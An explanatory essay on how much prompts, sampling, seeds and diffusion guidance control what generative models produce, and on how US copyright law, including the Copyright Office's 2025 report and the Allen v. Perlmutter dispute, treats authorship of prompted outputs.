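# How Much Prompting Controls What a Generative Model Produces

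## How a prompt becomes an output, and what copyright law asks of an author

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or video after training on very large collections of existing material. People direct it mainly through prompts, which are typed instructions. A prompt can be three words asking for a cartoon spaceship, or several pages on the characters, setting and tone of a story. How much of the output the prompt determines is partly a technical question, but it can also affect whether the output is protected by copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), concluded that prompts alone give people too little control over an output to make them its authors. Others, including some courts abroad, hold that detailed or repeated prompting can be enough. In the United States, an output with no human author has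 no copyright, so anyone may copy it and sell the copies.

How much a prompt controls the output also matters where ownership is not at issue. A bank or hospital that relies on an AI system may assure its customers that a human is in control of it, but that person often controls it mainly through written instructions. If those instructions leave much of the model's behaviour open, the person has less control than the assurance suggests. Human oversight, meaning a person's ability to understand, check, correct and stop what the system does, would then have to rely on something besides the prompt.

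### From prompt to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. Training fixes the numbers used in this calculation, and the prompt is part of the text they are applied to. In most commercial products, the user's prompt comes after a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer or operator.

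Suppose a user has asked for a story about a lighthouse keeper, and the program has written "The keeper opened the" so far. Suppose also that only three continuations have any real chance, with invented probabilities of 0.5 for "door", 0.3 for "letter" and 0.2 for "window". The program could always choose the most probable token, "door". Usually it samples instead, drawing a token at random with those odds, so over many runs about half the stories continue with "door", three in ten with "letter" and the rest with "window".

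A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws less likely options. At a temperature of *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which makes the most likely option even more likely, and a temperature of 2 takes their square roots, which gives the unlikely options a larger share.

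| Temperature | "door" | "letter" | "window" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.415 | 0.322 | 0.263 |

As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of "door" rises towards one and the randomness disappears.

One draw can redirect everything after it. If a letter appears in a story, the story will probably acquire a sender, some news and a reason for the keeper to leave, because every later probability depends on the word "letter". The chance of variation also grows with length. If the most probable token had a probability of 0.9 at every step, the probability that a passage of a hundred tokens would consist entirely of such tokens would be 0.9 to the hundredth power, or about one in 38,000. A model can thus be close to certain at each step and still almost never write the same page twice. The prompt still affects each draw because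 it remains in the text from which the model computes the probabilities, so a story about a lighthouse keeper rarely drifts to an unrelated subject.

### From prompt to picture

Many image models use a method called diffusion. In training, engineers add random noise to pictures with captions, and adjust a neural network until it can estimate, from the spoiled picture and its caption, what the noise was. Generation runs the other way. The program starts from a grid of random values, which the makers of the image generator Midjourney compare to television static. The network estimates which part of the grid is noise, on the supposition that the prompt describes the picture underneath. The program subtracts some of that noise and feeds the slightly cleaner grid back in. After some dozens of rounds a picture is left. (Many systems do all this on a compressed version of the image and expand it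 at the end.)

The strength of the prompt's influence is adjustable. In a common arrangement, the network makes two estimates in each round, *e*₀ without the prompt and *e*₁ with it, and the program uses *e*₀ + *w*(*e*₁ − *e*₀). Setting *w* to 1 gives the estimate with the prompt, while setting it to 7 multiplies the difference the prompt makes by seven. High values tend to make pictures match the prompt more closely, but also make them more alike.

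Another example, also with invented details, is the prompt "a lighthouse at dusk". In one field of static, the values just left of the centre happen to be a little darker than the rest. The early rounds, which settle the rough layout, turn that patch into a tower, and later rounds add a gallery, a lamp and wet rocks. In another field, the darker patch is to the right, so the tower ends up there. The tower's position depends on the static because the prompt specifies only a lighthouse and dusk.

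The static comes from a seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. Computers generate "random" numbers by formula, so the same seed gives the same static. Language models can also use seeds for their draws. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that Midjourney users who repeat both the prompt and the seed get nearly identical images, though systems with seeds cannot always guarantee perfect consistency. OpenAI promises only "mostly" deterministic results. A seed makes an output repeatable, but it does not let the user choose what the output contains. Someone who enters 123 as the seed cannot know which side the tower will be on until the picture appears.

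Some systems also use prompt rewriting, which automatically expands or rewords what the user typed before generation begins. The model then works from text that the user did not write and may never see. For example, ChatGPT turned users' requests into detailed prompts for DALL·E 3, an earlier image model from OpenAI.

The legal scholar Elmahjub (2025) argues in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* that because generation is probabilistic, it severs the causal chain between a person's intention and the finished expression. Elmahjub describes the prompt as less an instruction than an "initial condition in a stochastic system". That description fits the seed better, because diffusion starts from random noise, whereas the prompt enters the calculation at every step, as it does at every token when a model generates text. Nor does randomness explain the break between intention and expression.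 A user can remove nearly all of it by fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero, and still have no more control over whatever the prompt left open. Elmahjub's conclusion depends on how much prompts leave open and whether more words could specify the rest, both of which experiments can measure.

### What makes a person an author

Copyright protects expression but not ideas. The Copyright Act of 1976, the current federal statute, protects "original works of authorship" and excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". Anyone may write about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter from a dead brother, but each writer owns the expressive elements of their own version. In a text, these are the words and their arrangement, and in a picture, they are the particular shapes, colours and composition. A former president who publishes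 an autobiography cannot stop others from repeating its historical facts, but can stop them from copying his descriptions of the people he met.

That last example comes from *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court's leading decision on originality. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published white pages with about 7,700 listings. Feist wanted them for a directory covering a wider area, and used them even though Rural refused a licence. In Feist's directory, 1,309 listings were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copyists. The Court still ruled for Feist, because names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, which nobody originates, and it found nothing creative in putting them in alphabetical order.

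The Court defined a work as original if its author made it independently, without copying, and it has some minimal creativity. Two poets who compose identical poems without knowing of each other therefore both hold a copyright. For creativity, "even a slight amount will suffice". Effort does not count towards originality. Some lower courts had protected directories as a reward for the labour of compiling them, a theory known as "sweat of the brow", but the Court rejected it.

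The low creativity threshold in *Feist* helps people who write prompts, since a prompt of any length will usually contain more creativity than an alphabetical list. But copyright does not protect labor alone, so spending a week revising prompts does not by itself earn protection. The Court also held that copyright covers only the components of a work that are original to its author, so a user can claim only the expressive elements of a picture that came from them.

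An author must also be human. In 2019 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, and named as its sole author the program that had generated it, the "Creativity Machine". The Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The court relied on provisions of the statute that make no sense for a machine: copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, an author's spouse and children can inherit rights in it, and a transfer needs a signature. Under the ruling, a work made with AI can still be copyrighted if its author is human, and that author may be the person who "created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Thaler argued in court that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but he had told the Office that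 the picture lacked traditional human authorship, and the judges treated the argument as waived.

On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) that the justices can still consider human authorship in a later case. Thaler's case therefore does not settle whether a person who writes prompts can claim copyright in the result.

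In interpreting the statute, the appeals court relied on a commission that Congress set up in 1974 to study new technology. The commission reported in 1978 that a computer is an inert instrument, "like a camera or a typewriter", capable of doing "only what it is directed to do". Elmahjub thinks the analogy is no longer convincing. The dispute is almost entirely about whether it still holds, and there is a legal precedent on cameras.

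In January 1882 the New York photographer Napoleon Sarony made a portrait of Oscar Wilde. A lithographic company copied it and sold or offered for sale 85,000 prints. When Sarony sued, the company argued that a photograph has no author because it merely reproduces, by mechanical means, whatever is in front of the lens. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sarony in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884). It defined an author as the one "to whom anything owes its origin", and relied on the trial court's findings that Sarony had given visible form to his own conception by posing Wilde, choosing and arranging the costume, draperies and accessories, setting the light and shade, and evoking Wilde's expression. The Court allowed that the company's argument might be true of the ordinary production of a photograph, but did not decide that question.

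They also drew on an English decision of the previous year, *Nottage v. Jackson*, which concerned a group portrait of the Australian cricketers. The owners of a London studio had arranged for the picture and sent an employee to take it. The English judges held that the employee was the author, and that arranging for the picture did not make the owners its authors. One judge identified the "effective cause" of the picture as the person who positions the sitters and so forms the image.

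Both sides of the argument over prompts can cite Sarony. A user who specifies pose, costume and light makes the same kind of choices Sarony made, and likewise leaves the physical making of the image to a machine. Elmahjub puts the user's keystrokes at less than 0.1% of the tokens in a finished work, but such a share cannot be the test of authorship, because light made every mark on Sarony's plate. The cases differ because a camera records a scene by fixed optics. Once Wilde had taken up the pose, that exact pose went onto the plate, down to the folds of the drapery. A prompt that reads "seated, velvet jacket, light from the left," by contrast, fits many poses, jackets and lights, and the model's training and random draws determine which ones appear.

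### Four things that "control" can mean

The word "control" covers at least four properties of a system, which researchers measure in different ways. People who disagree about prompts tend to treat control as a single quantity.

1. The output does what the prompt asked. Prompt adherence is the share of what a prompt asks for that appears in the output.
2. The same request gives the same result. Output variance is how much outputs differ when the same prompt runs several times, so low variance means high repeatability.
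3. Small rewordings have small effects. Prompt sensitivity is how much the output changes when the wording of a prompt changes but its meaning does not.
4. A person can reach the result intended. Steerability is how well a person can bring a model to an output that the person has in mind.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. A program that returns the same stored photograph of a lighthouse for every prompt has zero output variance and zero prompt sensitivity, and nobody can steer it. A diffusion model with a fixed seed is just as repeatable, but changing "dusk" to "twilight" in the prompt might move the lighthouse across the frame. Another model might adhere perfectly to a prompt for a lighthouse at dusk, including both in every picture, yet never draw the same lighthouse twice. Repeatability is probably the least relevant of the four to authorship. The U.S. Copyright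 Office also focuses on how much control a person had, and does not require an author to have been able to predict the result.

Steerability is the hardest of the four properties to infer from the others, because it depends on what the person wanted, which lies outside the prompt. Someone who pictures a squat red lighthouse with a broken lamp and types "a lighthouse at dusk" can get an image that matches the prompt but not the picture in their head. Someone else may discover after twenty attempts that an odd phrase produces exactly the image she wanted, even though most of the phrase has little effect on the image. Her prompt would score badly on adherence. Steerability is also the closest of the four to the finding in Sarony's favour, that the portrait came "entirely from his own original mental conception". An experimenter can test it directly by showing people a target picture and measuring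 how close their prompts bring a model's output to it.

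## The US Copyright Office's case that prompts give too little control

The U.S. Copyright Office based its conclusion about prompts on court decisions about commissioned work, what AI companies tell their users, a handful of generated images, and more than 10,000 public comments, about half of which addressed whether AI outputs can be copyrighted. It ran no experiments on steerability. A year after its January 2025 report, it defended the conclusion in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its brief in a lawsuit over a picture that took hundreds of prompts to make.

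### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

In 2022 Jason Allen used Midjourney to create *Theatre D'Opera Spatial*, which won a state art competition. That September he applied to register the picture, named himself as its sole author, and did not mention AI. But the picture had attracted national press coverage, and the Office learned how he had made it. An examiner asked to see his prompts.

Allen refused to disclose his prompts. He said that doing so could be like explaining a magic trick, which seems far less impressive once people know how it works. Instead he listed the categories his prompts had covered, including subject, type of scene, genre, tone, use of colour, composition, and style or era. He had entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned a grid of four images. He eventually picked one image, had Midjourney generate four variations on it, and accepted one of those.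 Then he enlarged it, retouched it in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with another AI program.

The examiner agreed that Allen had added "new creative authorship" to the generated image, and offered to register the picture if he included a brief statement limiting his claim to what he had made himself. The Office asks the same of anyone who publishes a new edition of a novel that is out of copyright. The publisher can claim the new introduction and illustrations but must exclude the novel. Allen would not disclaim the generated image, so the Office refused to register the picture, and it upheld its refusal both times he asked it to reconsider. In September 2024 he sued in the federal district court in Colorado, in the case now known as *Allen v. Perlmutter*.

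The two sides disagree about the image as it came out of Midjourney. Allen's Photoshop work was probably registrable, so the dispute is narrower than press accounts of an artist denied copyright might suggest. Because Allen did not disclose his prompts, the Office could not compare them with the image. It had to argue from the nature of prompts in general and from how Midjourney worked.

### Directions to an artist

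The U.S. Copyright Office starts from the rule that copyright does not protect ideas. It says prompts "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectible ideas." In one of its examples, a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user chooses the topic, form and style, but the model produces the rhyme scheme, the structure and the words of each line. The Office reads Allen's list the same way. "Renaissance art" names a style, and many painters could work in that style without producing the same picture.

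A sufficiently creative prompt may have its own copyright as a piece of writing, and the Office accepts that a highly detailed one could describe the expressive elements the user wants to see. But it argues that a description does not control how the system turns it into an output. The argument therefore depends on who carries out the idea and how much that party decides along the way. Courts have had to work this out in disputes between people who commission creative work and people who make it.

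The leading case is *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989). A nonprofit organisation had conceived a sculpture and asked an artist to make it, and each side then claimed to be the author. The U.S. Supreme Court described an author as, in general, the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression." The artist qualified as an author because he had sketched the design and executed it. A year earlier, the D.C. Circuit had found that the organisation could not become even a joint author merely by commissioning the sculpture and giving detailed suggestions and directions.

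In *S.O.S., Inc. v. Payday, Inc.* (1989), another federal appeals court took the same approach to software. A company's representative had told programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort data, but she wrote none of the code, and the court held that she was not an author. The home builder in *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990) was not an author either, though he gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and approved the finished drawings.

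*Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991) reached the opposite result. Andrien had assembled a set of maps and taken them to a printer, whose staff brought them to a common scale, relettered the street names, and marked diving sites and other points of interest. He did none of this work himself, but the court treated him as the author because he had directed it "in specific detail" and the printer had not changed the substance of what he had expressed. The court allowed this kind of delegation only where the other party's work is "rote or mechanical transcription." Novelists likewise keep their copyright when someone else prints their books.

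The outcome in these cases depended on how much the instructions left for somebody else to decide, not on who did the physical work or how many instructions someone gave. The programmers in *Payday* decided what code to write, while the printer in *Andrien* had almost nothing creative left to decide. The U.S. Copyright Office treats people who write prompts like the client in *Payday*, and thinks their position is in one respect weaker than an ordinary client's. Someone who hires an artist can oversee the work, direct it, and understand what the artist is contributing, whereas the user of an image generator gives an instruction and gets a finished picture.

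The comparison is imperfect because in each failed claim another person had done the creative work, so denying the client's claim did not leave the work without an author. When the Office denies a prompter's claim to a generated image, nobody else can be its author, since an AI system cannot be a co-author or an employee. The Office offers joint authorship only as a "helpful analogy." But the analogy identifies the factual question of whether a model that receives a prompt behaves more like Andrien's printer or Payday's programmers.

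### The cat, the bunny and the owls

To illustrate its argument that prompts give too little control, the U.S. Copyright Office entered one into Gemini, Google's chatbot. The prompt asked for a professional photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper in foggy, stormy weather, with "highly detailed wood" and a long string of terms for lighting, focus and resolution. The image included the spectacles and pipe but not the detailed wood. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose or expression, so the system determined them. A human hand, which the prompt did not mention, held the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

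The cat picture shows several kinds of failure. Adding the word "tabby" might have settled the colouring, so that gap is due as much to the prompt as to the model. The missing wood is stronger evidence against user control, because the Office had explicitly asked for it. The hand is stronger evidence still, because few people would think to specify that a cat should hold its newspaper in its own paws, and there is no obvious end to the oddities a prompt might need to rule out.

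In Allen's case, the U.S. Copyright Office cited Midjourney's own instructions to its users. Midjourney advised people to write short, simple prompts, focus on the main concepts, and avoid long lists. It cautioned that the system does not understand grammar or sentence structure as humans do, and that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. It said that anything a user left out "will be randomized." A company has little reason to understate how well customers can control its product, so these admissions are some evidence that prompts give limited control. But they describe the versions of Midjourney then in use, and a different model might handle long prompts and negatives much better.

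The record also contained sets of images. A prompt for a white bunny with low ears and a rainbow background, with the words "love, cute, happy," produced four pictures in which the animal, the pose, the camera angle, the floor and the rainbow all differed. Several of the bunnies had upright ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" (celadon is a green ceramic glaze) produced twelve green, owl-shaped pitchers with different outlines, shades of green and eye colours. A longer prompt described an elderly woman named Raya, appearing as a hologram inside a *Star Trek* spaceship. According to the Office, the woman in the picture was not elderly, the ship was not from *Star Trek*, and the picture included a large viewscreen that was not in the prompt.

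The Office uses the owl pictures to trace where the expression came from. It says randomness does not in itself bar registration. But if the prompt stays the same and the pictures change, the prompt cannot account for the changes. The prompt explains what the twelve pitchers have in common, roughly the idea of a green pitcher shaped like an owl. The differences come from the random starting noise and the model. The reasoning is sound, and it does not depend on flaws in Midjourney, because even a model that followed prompts perfectly would draw twelve different pitchers from only those three words.

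For the same reason, the owl images show little about longer prompts. A three-word prompt leaves almost everything open, but much less might be open with three hundred words. The Office also chose its examples to make a point and did not count how often outputs depart from prompts, so the images show that such failures happen but not how common they are. They also do not show what Allen's undisclosed words determined.

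The U.S. Copyright Office makes a more ambitious claim to cover his case as well. It argues that a written description of a complex image "will inevitably fail to describe important elements," and that Midjourney will randomise the rest "no matter how detailed" the prompt is. Several people who commented on the Office's study had similarly argued that moving from one medium to another, such as from a sentence to a picture or a tune, requires interpretation. Udio, a music generator, tells its users that the same text describes an infinite number of possible audio tracks.

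Some systems reword a prompt before generating from it. The U.S. Copyright Office considers the user's lack of control "even clearer" in these cases, because the system recasts the person's contribution in a different form, however detailed it was. This argument is stronger when the rewriting makes choices for the user, such as adding fog and lens flare, than when it only corrects clumsy grammar.

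### Re-rolling the dice

Allen's main evidence of control is the number of times he tried. The US Copyright Office answers that copyright does not reward effort, as the Supreme Court held in *Feist*. It also argues that a user who changes a prompt and submits it again is "re-rolling" the dice, which produces more outputs to choose from but no greater control over the process. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, compared this to spinning a roulette wheel until the ball lands somewhere the player likes. In the end, the user accepts the system's interpretation, and the Office rejects the theory of authorship by adoption, under which that acceptance could be enough to make the user an author.

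The U.S. Copyright Office applied this to Allen, arguing that nothing in the record suggests Midjourney took the 623 earlier prompts into account when it handled the last one. Each time, he could only accept the whole image or reject it and try again, much as an art collector might look over several attempts before accepting a painting. Courts have not treated requests for changes as authorship when a human makes the work, either. In *Geshwind v. Garrick* (1990), the court held that a producer was not the author of an animated clip he had ordered, though he had made suggestions and asked for changes in its details.

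Some arithmetic shows how far luck alone could have taken Allen. At four images a time, 624 prompts yield 2,496 images. Suppose that each had only a one in a thousand chance of satisfying him, and that no revision ever improved those odds. The probability that at least one of the images would satisfy him is then

1 − 0.999²⁴⁹⁶ ≈ 0.92.

So a person who could not steer Midjourney at all would have had about a 92% chance of getting a picture he liked. The odds are invented, but they show why making many attempts is poor evidence of control.

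It is also poor evidence of the opposite. Someone who replaces "owl" with "rabbit" will start getting rabbits, which they would be unlikely to get however many times they reran the owl prompt. Revising a prompt therefore changes the odds of getting a given image, while re-rolling the same dice leaves the odds unchanged. The dice metaphor holds only if, once the general subject is fixed, revisions do little to raise the chance of getting the particular picture the user wants. Allen's account also includes a step that fits the metaphor badly. The variations feature gave him four new images similar in overall style and composition to the one he had picked, so his earlier choice influenced the later images. A complete log of his prompts and images might have shown whether he was getting closer to the picture he wanted or just waiting for it to appear by chance.

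### What the Office does register

The Office does not object to AI as such. By January 2025 it had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material, and a year later it referred to thousands of registrations for works created using AI. In these cases it looks for a person's contribution in the finished work and limits the copyright to that contribution.

A drawing can meet this test. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses growing from it and uploaded the drawing to an image generator with a prompt for a photorealistic "young cyborg woman." In the output, *Rose Enigma*, the U.S. Copyright Office could still see the outline of the mask, the placement of the nose, mouth and cheekbones, the arrangement of the stems and buds, and four leaves. Kashtanova disclaimed the rest, including the realistic modelling of the lips and the shadows in the background. The Office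 registered the work in March 2023, with a note limiting the claim to the human drawing that remained "clearly perceptible."

Arranging generated images can also be enough for a copyright registration. Kashtanova had earlier registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, without saying that its pictures came from Midjourney. When the Office found out, it replaced the registration with a narrower one that covers the text Kashtanova wrote and their selection and arrangement of the images and text. It does not cover the individual images, even though Kashtanova described making them by trial and error with "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts."

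Editing a picture one region at a time falls somewhere in between. Midjourney has a tool that lets a user select part of an image and regenerate only that part from a new prompt. In the company's demonstration, a user adds a stream to a lithograph of a meadow trail. The U.S. Copyright Office says that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let a user control "the selection and placement of individual creative elements." It will judge case by case whether the result is original enough for copyright.

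In January 2025 the Office registered a picture made in this way, *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI image company Invoke, started with a generated image and regenerated chosen areas of it about 35 times. The Office refused his application at first, then accepted it after he submitted a time-lapse video of the process. The registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of the generated material, but not the generated pieces themselves. Those pieces all came from a model, as Allen's image did, but Keirsey could show that he had decided where each one went.

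Ankit Sahni made *SURYAST* by running his photograph of a sunset over a building through an AI painting program called RAGHAV, with an instruction to apply the style of Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The U.S. Copyright Office's Review Board refused to register the image in December 2023. Like Kashtanova with *Rose Enigma*, Sahni had supplied his own work, but the Office says that the output did not clearly show the photograph and that he had too little creative control over what RAGHAV generated.

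Sahni sued over the refusal on May 8, 2026. As IP & Media Law Updates noted in *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), his facts may be stronger than Allen's, because he started from his own photograph, and it is unclear what the Office would have him disclaim. The Office's difficulty is that "perceptible" is a matter of degree. Style transfer usually changes a photograph's texture and colour much more than its layout, and the layout can be one of the photographer's creative choices.

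### How far the conclusion reaches

The US Copyright Office limits its conclusion about prompts to the technology it examined. It says it might have to decide differently if later systems gave users enough control over expressive elements, and it can imagine a system whose own contribution becomes as mechanical as that of Andrien's printer. Progress could also reduce users' control, for instance through better automatic rewriting of prompts.

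The U.S. Copyright Office also limits its argument in a footnote to its brief. It says that Allen's case does not concern models released in early 2025 that let users, to some extent, revise an image step by step with plain-English instructions. This concession affects the argument about dice. A user who can tell a model to make a dress green and leave the rest of the picture alone is building on the previous result, so the 624th instruction does depend on the 623 before it. The court's decision about Allen will concern Midjourney as it was in 2022.

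These limits are hard to reconcile with the claim that written descriptions inevitably leave out important elements. If language itself causes the omissions, text prompts alone can never fully determine a complex picture, however good the model. But the claim may describe only the prompts people typically write and the models they have used so far, in which case the Office's conclusion could stop being true. The Office does not say which it means. It may not need to, since an author does not have to determine everything in a work, but then it would have to explain how much the author must determine.

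No court had answered that question by late May 2026. *Thaler v. Perlmutter* does not help much because, as Reed Smith noted in *DOJ Files SCOTUS Brief Opposing Thaler's Bid* (2026), Thaler's application described his picture as created "autonomously by machine," so the judges had no human contribution to assess. They expressly left open how much creative direction a person must give when using AI as a tool. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) observed that neither the Office nor the courts have set a bright line for how much human contribution copyright requires.

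A ruling in *Allen* would probably be the first to address the question directly. In August 2025, Allen asked the court to rule in his favour without a trial, and the Office made its own such request on January 16, 2026. The case was still pending on May 28, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). However, because Allen is challenging an agency's decision, the judge interprets the statute independently but defers to the Office on the facts if a reasonable person could accept its evidence. The judge could therefore uphold the finding that Midjourney prompts give little control without deciding whether it is correct. The Office says that if Allen wins, the court should send his application back for reconsideration rather than order registration.

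### The claims that experiments can test

What counts as an idea, and how much control an author needs, are legal questions. But the Office's answers also depend on claims about how generative models behave, and researchers can check those:

1. Models often omit things that a prompt asks for and add things that it does not. Measuring this means counting, over many prompts, how many of the requested elements appear in the output.
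2. The same prompt produces outputs that differ in their expressive elements, and not just in trivial details.
3. Revising a prompt gives a user no more control than running it again. A fair test would give two groups the same target and the same number of images, and let only one group change its wording.
4. However long a prompt is, it leaves important elements of a complex picture open. Experiments can show how quickly the gaps shrink as prompts grow, and whether they ever close.
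5. Automatic prompt rewriting reduces the user's control. To find out, an experimenter could run the same requests with the rewriting switched on and off.
6. Models that edit an existing image on instruction give users more control than the Midjourney of 2022 did. The Office implies this by leaving them out of its case against Allen, and if it is true, a finding about his prompts may not apply to someone using a newer system.

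## The case that prompting can be authorship

The case for prompting as authorship does not require the user to have decided everything in the picture. Jason Allen came close to claiming that he had in *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial* (2024), where he said he had directed the whole selection and arrangement of elements in *Theatre D'Opera Spatial*. But in a passage of his August 2025 motion that the U.S. Copyright Office quotes, he claimed only that "at least some" of the work reflects his creative decisions. He argues in the motion, which *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025) summarises, that courts have never refused a photographer copyright for lack of "sufficient control" over the exact result. He believes the Office has invented a requirement for people who use AI.

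### How little an author must contribute

Edward Lee, a law professor at Chicago-Kent, filed a brief supporting Allen in September 2025. He had already set out the theory at length in *Prompting Progress* (2024), which proposes a "bare minimum" test. A person is the author of a work if they originated it without copying, gave it some visible form, and were at least minimally creative in selecting or arranging its elements. The test does not require the author to predict the result or to rule out chance. Lee points out that the Copyright Act treats each version of a work as a separate work, which suits authors who discover what they are making as they go.

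Most prompted pictures would pass this test, but they would earn only a "thin" copyright, which stops little beyond near-identical copies. A prompt of one or two words would usually fail. When Lee typed "love" into Midjourney, he concluded that he could not claim any of the resulting images unless he refined one further, for instance by moving or changing some of its elements. A machine-generated picture with no human selection or arrangement would also fail, and Allen accepts that limit too.

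Lee treats text differently from images. He thinks an essay or novel that a model wrote from prompts would probably have no copyright, because a literary author has to compose the words. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory. Someone who gives a model a forty-page outline selects and arranges far more elements than someone who describes a picture in a paragraph, yet only the second person would get a copyright. Lee calls his views on media other than images preliminary, but for text he evidently wants to find the person's own expression in the output, which is close to what the Office wants for pictures.

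In a brief to the Supreme Court in Thaler's case, Bishop (2026) relied on the same low threshold, arguing that human creativity is essential but that "the tiniest amount will suffice." This line of argument doesn't answer the U.S. Copyright Office's objection to Allen's picture, which was that he had not created most of it, not that it was insufficiently creative. *Feist* also limits copyright to what originates with the author. A request for a walrus conducting a brass band in a launderette is surely creative enough, but it leaves open who originated the walrus's pose, and a low bar for creativity would not settle that question however much the models improved.

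Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, three copyright scholars, took a narrower position in an October 2023 comment to the Office, arguing that sufficiently detailed prompts should count as authorship. According to Lee, the comment follows an approach that Samuelson had favoured since 1986, under which the user of a program is the author of its output if the user made an original selection or arrangement of the elements. This position depends more heavily on what models do, because a long prompt supports a claim to the picture only if the model carries the details over.

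Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, agrees that prompting can be creative. He argued in a 2023 article that creativity will increasingly lie in asking the right question, while the model does most of the work of answering it. He expects that work, which copyright has traditionally rewarded, to go unprotected, so any protection would rest on the creativity of the question. Allen, by contrast, seeks copyright in the picture and disclaims it in his prompts. Lemley also expects infringement to be hard to prove. Courts commonly infer copying from the similarity of two works, but two similar pictures would be poor evidence that one user had copied the other's prompt.

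### The camera

Allen's favourite comparison is with photography. In his complaint, he argues that a photographer conceives and sets up a shot, and a mechanical process then produces the image. Nobody disputes that the photographer is the author. Allen says he likewise conceived an image, wrote a prompt, and revised it until the output matched what he had in mind.

American courts have been generous to photographers since *Sarony*. *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses a 1921 ruling in which Judge Learned Hand upheld copyright in photographs of trademarked images in a jewellery trade periodical. Hand wrote that no photograph, however simple, "can be unaffected by the personal influence of the author." Szynol (2025) describes a more extreme case, a dispute over the Netflix series *Tiger King*. The trial court found some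 originality in the angle, lighting and framing of footage that the operator had shot by "placing the camera on a tripod and leaving it running." If so little involvement is enough for originality, hundreds of considered prompts seem to easily qualify.

The U.S. Copyright Office replies that *Sarony* did not make every photograph copyrightable. It quotes the later decision in *Meshwerks v. Toyota*, where Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, read *Sarony* as protecting a photograph to the extent that it reflects the photographer's decisions about things like pose, background and lighting. Other elements stay free for anyone to use. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television*, a photographer had photographed a father carrying his daughter piggyback near a church. The court held that his copyright did not cover the pose, their clothes, or the church against a bright blue sky. Sarony could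 point to the costume and draperies he had chosen, but by the Office's account, Allen did not claim to have specified the number of people in his picture, the colours of particular dresses, or the position of the lights.

The tripod case helps Allen less than it first appears to. The operator contributed very little creativity but determined much of the image, because the camera's position and lens fixed where everything in front of it would appear in the frame. A prompt can be far more imaginative yet determine far less of the image. The low threshold in *Feist* applies to creativity, so it cannot make up for this lack of control.

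Hand also thought that no two photographs would be quite alike. The Office makes a similar observation about Midjourney's pictures but draws the opposite conclusion. Both can be right. Two photographers at the same spot produce different pictures because they make different choices, while a photographer who repeats the same set-up in the same light gets nearly the same picture. A Midjourney user who repeats the same words gets a different picture each time, and the user's choices don't explain the difference.

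The strength of the Office's reply depends on how closely models follow prompts. Suppose that a prompt asks for three singers, the middle one in green with her left arm raised and the light coming from above her right shoulder, and that the model draws exactly that. The user would then have put those details in the picture, much as Sarony chose Wilde's costume for the photograph. The Office could still call each detail on its own an idea, but the combination would look increasingly like an arrangement. In his complaint, Allen describes more than the general categories that the Office quotes, including women in Victorian dresses and space helmets, a stage, an audience, and a large circular window. He has not said whether he asked for anything more exact.

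### Pollock's paint and the photographer's luck

Chance has long played a part in art that copyright protects. Allen cites Jackson Pollock's drip paintings, which look random but came from a deliberate method. Supporters of the same argument mention wildlife photographers, who cannot control where an animal stands. According to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), Allen's motion calls unforeseen results a "cornerstone" of the creative process. As IP & Media Law Updates describes it, the complaint is that the Office applies a double standard, tolerating luck from camera users but requiring precise control from AI users.

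In its 2025 report, the Office answered that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the place of each addition, and carried out these choices with his own body movements. A wildlife photographer chooses the angle, location and exposure. Chance operates within limits the artist has set. A splash may land an inch from where Pollock meant it to go, but it will be the colour he loaded on the brush, and it will fall roughly where he swung his arm.

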